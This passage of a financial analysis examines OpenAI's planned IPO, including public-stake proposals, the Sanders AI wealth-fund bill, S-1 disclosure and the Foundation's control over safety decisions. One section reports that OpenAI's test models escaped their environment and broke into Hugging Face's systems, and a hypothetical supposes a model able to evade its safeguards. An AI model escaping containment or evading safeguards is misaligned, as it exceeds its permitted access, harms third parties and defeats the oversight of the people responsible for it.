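Altman first suggested a public stake in AI companies to President Trump in early 2025, and by June 2026 the talks centred on companies voluntarily giving the government shares, possibly to fund dividends for all American households (Fortune (2026)). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might contribute 5% of its equity. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to do the same. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

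At the autumn valuation, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $470 per US household. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each household would get about $23 a year. Adding 5% of Anthropic, at its share price in early December, would raise that to about $65. The payment would be much larger if Google and Meta joined, but Quartz (2026) reported it was unclear whether other companies would agree.

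The plan also had no legal basis. Trump's administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that no mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in AI companies. The government acquired its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip making, and a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

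Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a PR stunt, and one who owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move". They may be right about the motive, but they had a reason to dislike the offer, because a gift of shares would dilute their own holdings.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own ten times as much. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). He argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of millions of people, so the public deserves a share of the profits.

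*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is enough to pay that amount. But for a half share to be worth $7 trillion, the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth only about $1.8 trillion at the time. Most of the value would have to come from larger technology companies, which the bill would force to separate their AI businesses from the rest.

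The fund would also struggle to get cash from OpenAI. Half of the company would be worth $625 billion at the autumn valuation, and a 5% annual payout on that would be about $31 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. To pay dividends while OpenAI makes losses, the fund would have to sell shares or rely on profitable companies such as Google.

If AI companies fell in value, the public would lose expected dividends but no savings, because it would have paid nothing for its shares, while IPO buyers could lose the money they invested.

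### Taxes

The simplest alternative is to tax the companies. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, responded to the 5% proposal with "JUST. TAX. THEM." The US government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it would receive part of any profit OpenAI makes without owning shares. If OpenAI earned $130 billion before tax in a year, the government would collect about $27 billion, or $200 per household.

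That money could be years away, because OpenAI doesn't expect substantial profits until about 2030 and US companies can use past losses to reduce later tax bills. A tax on revenue or tokens would raise money sooner, but a 5% tax on OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue would bring in only $1.75 billion, and OpenAI could pass some of the cost on to its customers.

| Way of sharing OpenAI's gains | Amount | Per US household | Who pays |
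|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical IPO allocation for individuals | $12bn of shares | $90 | The people who buy |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | about $280bn of shares | $2,100, spent on causes the Foundation chooses | Nobody new, as it already owns the shares |
| 5% public stake | $62.5bn of shares | $470 | Existing shareholders, through dilution |
| Sanders bill, OpenAI's part only | $625bn of shares | $4,700 | Existing shareholders, through dilution |
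| 21% tax on a $130bn profit | $27bn a year | $200 a year | OpenAI, and so its shareholders |

*The first four rows assume a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The share amounts are one-off values, not yearly payments.*

### How ownership could affect regulation

Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government that owned shares in AI companies would have an incentive to make sure they never fail. This conflict of interest was already visible in July, when the White House was deciding how soon OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models while the company was discussing the 5% stake. A delay could have reduced the value of the government's shares.

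Sanders sees public ownership as a way to control AI companies. Under his bill, a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harm Americans. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) similarly argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that government stakes bring "civic dividends" that critics overlook. The result would depend on whether the people in charge cared more about the fund's returns or about restraining the companies.

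Selling shares to individuals could create a milder version of the same conflict. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo randomly gave some Israeli voters financial assets before the 2015 election. Those voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process, apparently because owning assets made them think more about the economic cost of conflict. If owning OpenAI shares had a similar effect, millions of small shareholders might be less willing to support rules that could lower the company's value.

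That gives OpenAI a political reason, as well as a financial one, to want many shareholders. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation and weak profits. Friar says wide ownership would help AI earn trust, but shareholders also have a reason to hope the company deserves their trust. With an average stake of $90 per household, the effect would probably be small.

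The plans for public ownership could also cost IPO investors money. If OpenAI gave the government 5% of its shares after listing, someone with $1,000 invested would lose about $50 through dilution. Under the Sanders bill, that person would lose about $500 but recover it within a year through the promised dividend. Someone with $20,000 invested would lose $10,000 and need about ten years of dividends to recover it. If Congress settled the question before the IPO, the offer price would reflect the outcome, and earlier investors would bear the cost.

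## What shareholders would be told and what they would control

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks. An IPO would require the company to publish audited accounts, but new shareholders would have very little power because a charity chooses its directors.

### What a public S-1 must contain

A company of OpenAI's size has to include the following in its S-1:

- three years of audited results, with management's explanation of them
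- the main risks to the business
- the pay of its top executives
- the holdings of directors, executives and anyone with more than 5% of the voting shares
- dealings above $120,000 with "related parties", such as directors, executives, large shareholders and their families

OpenAI can keep its draft confidential while SEC staff review it, but it must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before the roadshow, when executives present the shares to investors. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October and set its offer price 23 days later. That isn't long to study several hundred pages, so most individuals will depend on summaries by journalists and analysts.

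Until OpenAI publishes its S-1, individual investors can't read the company's own account of its risks, executive pay and ownership, as Dujmovic (2026) points out in the investment newsletter article *OpenAI’s Revolving Door Leadership Leaves Big Questions Ahead of Its IPO*. The filing would also settle several factual disputes, though some only partly.

| Disputed or unknown | What the S-1 should show |
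|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 loss | Audited figures to confirm or correct the leaked $20.9bn operating loss |
| The reported $38bn cap on payments to Microsoft | Probably the amount, because it matters so much to future profit |
| Whether OpenAI can reduce its computing commitments | The main obligations and their dates, though companies may black out some contract terms |
| Whether recent investors have a ratchet | Any extra shares they would receive if the offer price is low |
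| Whose shares are for sale, and how many are for individuals | The number of new and existing shares, and any reserved portion |
| Altman's interests in OpenAI's business partners | Deals in which he has a material interest |

In May, ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to vet OpenAI's filings because of Altman's reported investments in companies that have done business with OpenAI. They argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). An S-1 would list OpenAI's deals with those companies, but readers would still have to judge whether OpenAI got a fair price. Altman has no equity in OpenAI, so his outside investments could affect his wealth more than OpenAI's share price does.

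OpenAI's S-1 will probably omit the company's forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027, although much of the valuation depends on it. Companies rarely put forecasts in an S-1, because the law that protects listed companies from lawsuits over honest forecasts doesn't cover IPOs.

Companies can also leave out information investors would want. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained that SpaceX's amended S-1 didn't mention that most co-founders of its AI business, xAI, had left between February and late March, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. OpenAI's filing could face the same complaint, since by a count Dujmovic cites, 13 prominent leaders had left or stepped back in 2026. Some did so for health reasons, and one person familiar with the company described the departures as an overdue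 removal of weak managers, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

### Altman and Friar's reported disagreement

As chief executive and finance chief, Altman and Friar would both have to sign OpenAI's S-1, and buyers could sue them if it contained a serious misstatement. Investors therefore have reason to care whether the two agree about the company's finances.

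In early April, The Information reported that Altman had left Friar out of important financial meetings. Since August 2025, Friar had reported to Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, rather than to Altman. Nusca (2026) questions this arrangement in *Things are getting weird on OpenAI’s leadership team*. Friar reportedly doubted a 2026 listing because of the reporting requirements for public companies.

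The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 April that Friar was worried about paying for future computing. She wanted more disciplined spending, which had caused disagreement with Altman, according to *OpenAI CFO reportedly at odds with Sam Altman over missed revenue target* (Edwards, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* reports that the board had also questioned Altman's strategy of signing ever more computing deals.

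In their joint reply, Altman and Friar said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can" (The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*). They clearly denied disagreeing about that goal, but they could still disagree about how much compute the company can afford.

In *OpenAI’s Never-Ending Soap Opera*, Martin Peers of The Information thought it unlikely that the two could credibly pitch an IPO together, and considered Friar "vulnerable to replacement". Simo left her post in July for health reasons and stayed on as an adviser, while Friar was still finance chief in December, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). Estrada expects Friar to play a leading role in the listing.

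OpenAI did not list in 2026, which is consistent with Friar's reported view on timing. Its spending plans have grown since April, so either Altman prevailed or faster revenue growth persuaded Friar. Her signature on an S-1 would be better evidence of agreement than the joint statement, because she would be legally responsible for what she signed.

### The SEC's plans to require less disclosure

OpenAI may also have to tell its shareholders less after the IPO than large companies do today. In May 2026 the SEC proposed three relevant changes as part of chairman Paul Atkins's campaign to "make IPOs great again".

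The first proposal, from 5 May, would let companies file detailed reports every six months instead of every quarter. If OpenAI had been a listed company reporting that way in 2026, it would have shown an adjusted operating loss of about 138% of revenue for the first half. Quarterly reports would have shown the loss worsening from 122% of revenue in the first quarter to 150% in the second. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (Atkins, 2026) notes that companies could still announce quarterly results voluntarily.

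The second proposal, from 19 May, concerns "large accelerated filers", the companies with the strictest duties, including tighter deadlines and an independent audit of their internal controls. The SEC would raise the threshold for this group from $700 million of publicly traded shares to $2 billion and exempt every company for its first five years on the stock market, according to The American Bazaar.

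OpenAI would benefit from the five-year exemption, though not from the new threshold. If it lists in the first half of 2027, current rules would probably require the first auditor's opinion on its controls in early 2029. Under the proposal, OpenAI could avoid one until at least 2032. These opinions are far from perfect, and Nvidia's auditor has just withdrawn one, but without them shareholders would have only management's word that the controls work.

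The third proposal would let more listed companies sell additional shares quickly, which mainly large, established ones can do now. OpenAI may need to raise money repeatedly, so the change could give its shareholders less warning before new shares dilute their stakes.

All three were still proposals in July (WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates*, 2026). The comment period for the two issued on 19 May closed on 20 July (National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offerings and Reporting Framework*, 2026), and the SEC's commissioners have to vote again before any of the three becomes a rule.

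The case for lighter rules is that fewer companies go public than in the 1990s and the biggest startups stay private for longer, according to Axios' *SEC announces new rules to "make IPOs great again"* (2026). If less paperwork persuaded companies to list earlier, individuals could buy before most of the growth. OpenAI has said that parts of its plans are easier to carry out as a private company, which gives this argument some support. But lighter rules now would come too late for individuals to buy OpenAI early.

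### EyesOnOpenAI's objection

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of over 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose each governance risk and what it could cost investors. Coalition members Aguilar and Bracy (2026) argue in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the SEC should pause the IPO or attach conditions until OpenAI makes these disclosures. They say OpenAI would be the first charity-controlled company of its kind to go public.

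Two of the coalition's concerns could cost shareholders money. California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. Also, when OpenAI restructured in 2025, no independent appraiser confirmed that its nonprofit received fair value for what it gave up, so a court or regulator could order OpenAI to give the nonprofit more shares. The coalition has separately asked California for an independent valuation before the IPO (Economic Security Project).

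If the nonprofit owned 22% of OpenAI and a court raised its stake to 30% by making the company issue new shares, the other owners' combined stake would fall from 78% to 70%, and each would lose about 10% of their holding's value. The nonprofit also has rights to further shares, worth about $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

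The five-year exemption would cover new companies of every size and mostly concerns reports after the listing, although Aguilar and Bracy describe the SEC's plans as requiring less disclosure from higher-valued IPOs. Their worry better fits a later step, the rewrite of Regulation S-K that Atkins (2026) also promises in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations*. Regulation S-K sets most disclosure rules outside the financial statements, and the rewrite would focus it on what is "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. OpenAI's unusual control structure would almost certainly pass that test. It is less clear how much detail OpenAI would have to give about unlikely but expensive outcomes, such as a court-ordered transfer of shares.

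### How the Foundation controls OpenAI

OpenAI Group PBC would sell the shares. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most work) benefits all of humanity.

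The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns ordinary shares in OpenAI and also Class N stock, a special class that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

These two holdings are separate. The Foundation's 22% of the ordinary shares gives it a reason to care about profit, because it would lose $22 billion if OpenAI's value fell by $100 billion. But if it sold all of those shares, it could still choose the board and would lose nothing if the value fell again.

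The Foundation must also approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of major assets and any new class of shares with a vote on directors. An investor who disliked the management therefore couldn't take control by buying up shares, as is possible at an ordinary listed company.

When deciding safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release. OpenAI accepted these terms in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it restructured.

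Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI safety advocates, doubts that the Foundation is independent enough to use these powers. In September, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the board of the company it oversees. OpenAI had promised a second director who would not sit on both boards by late October 2026 but hadn't yet named one. The campaign found no sign that the safety committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff.

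It has also asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive the IPO. Buyers should check the S-1 for the answer and for whether ordinary shareholders have any say in removing directors.

### If the Foundation delays a profitable model

OpenAI could face a real conflict between safety and profit. In July 2026, it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. In August it slowed its training while it added safeguards.

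Imagine that OpenAI, now listed, has a new model that should bring in $2 billion a month. The safety committee finds that the model can evade its safeguards and delays the release by six months. OpenAI loses $12 billion of revenue, and about $5.2 billion of gross profit at its 2025 margin of 43%. The lost profit is only 0.4% of a $1.25 trillion valuation, but investors fear that customers will move to Anthropic for good. The share price falls by 10%, so someone with $1,000 of shares loses $100.

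That shareholder can't vote out the directors, because the Foundation appoints them. A lawsuit claiming that the directors should have put profit first would probably fail, since OpenAI's charter forbids them to consider profit in a safety decision. Delaware law also limits who can sue a listed benefit corporation for balancing competing interests badly. The people suing must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so 2,000 people with $1,000 of shares each would have to sue together.

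Buyers could sue if the S-1 had left out the committee's power to delay a model, but OpenAI would surely list that power among its risks. So in practice, a shareholder can either keep the shares or sell them at the lower price.

Shareholders would be just as powerless if the directors released a dangerous model. The attorneys general could act on the promises OpenAI made to them, but there is little history of shareholders suing to enforce a company's mission. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, written before the restructuring was final, reports that no Delaware benefit corporation had ever been held liable for failing to pursue its mission.

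### Whether the Foundation's control costs shareholders money

Aguilar and Bracy call the structure a liability because OpenAI has duties to the public that its competitors don't. They expect ordinary investors to bear the cost when those duties conflict with profit. In Dujmovic's example, investors applying a 10% discount for governance and management risks would have taken $85 billion off the March valuation.

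But a delay can also save shareholders money. Suppose the model in the example could cause an accident that would halve OpenAI's value, a loss of $625 billion. The six-month delay would be worth its $5.2 billion cost if it reduced the chance of that accident by about 0.8 percentage points. Managers under pressure to meet a quarterly target might not choose to delay, especially if people outside the company would suffer most of the harm.

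The safety committee has used its power, though apparently not often. Kolter testified in May that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said the company had not pushed back. OpenAI's revenue grew almost 50% in the third quarter despite slower training in August. That is weak evidence that safety measures cost the company little, because the revenue came from models it had already released.

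Other companies have prospered under a similar arrangement. A foundation owns about 28% of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but holds about 77% of the votes, and the company was among Europe's most valuable for years. When its shares slumped in 2025, the foundation forced out the chairman and six other directors, and the other shareholders didn't have enough votes to stop it. That foundation wanted better commercial results, whereas OpenAI's could one day overrule the company to put other goals ahead of them.

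The consumer group Public Citizen objected to an earlier version of OpenAI's structure, arguing that the nonprofit would serve the business instead of controlling it, and that the business would escape the accountability to shareholders that listed companies normally face. If that is right, investors give up their votes and the public gets little protection in return.

OpenAI's leaders have given mixed signals about whether the mission or financial results come first. In October, Altman told Vanity Fair that the mission would come before the share price, and that if the price dropped, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). Two months later, Brockman wrote a memo making "time-discounted revenue", which presumably gives more weight to money that arrives sooner, the company's "north star" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its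 ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). That goal doesn't guarantee profit either, since a company can raise revenue by selling its product for less than it costs to provide.

Judging by the record so far, the Foundation is unlikely to cost shareholders much in an ordinary year. It matters most in a crisis, when a few directors might stop OpenAI's most valuable product, or fail to stop it, and shareholders would have no say in the decision.

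### The terms Anthropic's shareholders accepted

Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no control either. According to Fortune's October account of its filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote through a single share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. The holding company loses it only once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days.

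This weakens Aguilar and Bracy's claim that OpenAI faces constraints no other technology company shares. No charity controls Anthropic, but the company has also given people outside the business the power to choose most of its directors. The main difference is that Anthropic's founders keep a decisive vote on other matters, while Altman has no comparable block of shares at OpenAI and depends on a board that the Foundation appoints.

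Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite their weak voting rights, and on the first day of trading they paid well above the offer price. Weak voting rights alone are therefore unlikely to keep buyers away from OpenAI. But Anthropic was close to breaking even, and shareholders tend to mind their lack of votes more when a company is losing money.
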